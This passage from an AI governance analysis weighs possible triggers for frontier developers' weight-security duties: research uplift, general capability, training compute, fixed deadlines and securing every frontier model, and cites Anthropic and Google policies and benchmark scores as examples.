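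The research trigger could matter most at the higher security levels, where a developer has to defend against states. Google has no other threshold that calls for SL4. But under Anthropic's older policy, research uplift wasn't the only possible reason for stronger security. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and listed it with those that would need more than ASL-3.

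### Other ways to start the duty

If research uplift is hard to measure and rarely comes first, a developer could use a simpler trigger.

General capability is the closest substitute. Research draws on programming, reasoning and the ability to work through long tasks, so a model that does much better on tests of these will probably be a better research assistant. Outsiders can run many of the tests once a model is on sale. Anthropic has already taken this approach by promising a sabotage report for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which avoided a dispute about exactly where the AI R&D-4 threshold lies. But a combined score can rise because a model has improved at something unrelated to research, and the company still decides which models count as "clearly more capable".

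Training compute is a useful trigger because a laboratory knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can have the security ready before the weights exist. An auditor could also check the amount without testing the model. But research ability can improve without a new large training run. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and the RE-Bench score rose from 1.04 to 1.27. Google tested the newer model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to answer, so some of the gain may have come from that extra computing power. A trigger that counted only the compute for a new base model could miss improvements from building on an existing model or from using more computing power to answer. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit less meaningful each year.

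If the duty begins on a fixed date, nobody has to measure the model. A laboratory could promise to reach SL4 by a certain month, order the hardware and hire the staff, and outsiders could see whether it had kept its word. This suits the parts of security that take longest. But the date might be too late if progress is fast, or needlessly expensive if it is slow, and a company can revise its own schedule. The wording of the goal also matters. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met a goal in its safety roadmap, to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Launching a project is easy to verify, but it doesn't protect any weights until the project succeeds.

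The broadest option is to secure every frontier model to the same standard. This would cover in-house models as well as those on sale, and nobody would have to decide whether a model's main danger was weapons, hacking or research. It would also address the one-off gain, since a thief gets that from any leading model. A developer could define "frontier" as better than the best open-weight model, so that the duty would end once the public had something as good. SL3 for all such models seems affordable for the largest companies, some of which may already be close to it. SL4 would be much harder to justify for every frontier model, because it would slow work on models that give a thief little help.

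A developer could also combine these triggers by applying SL3 to every frontier model, building the capacity for SL4 by a fixed date, and switching SL4 on when its researchers' productivity passes an agreed level. It would then use research uplift only to decide when to turn on defences that already exist, so measuring uplift a few months late would do less damage.
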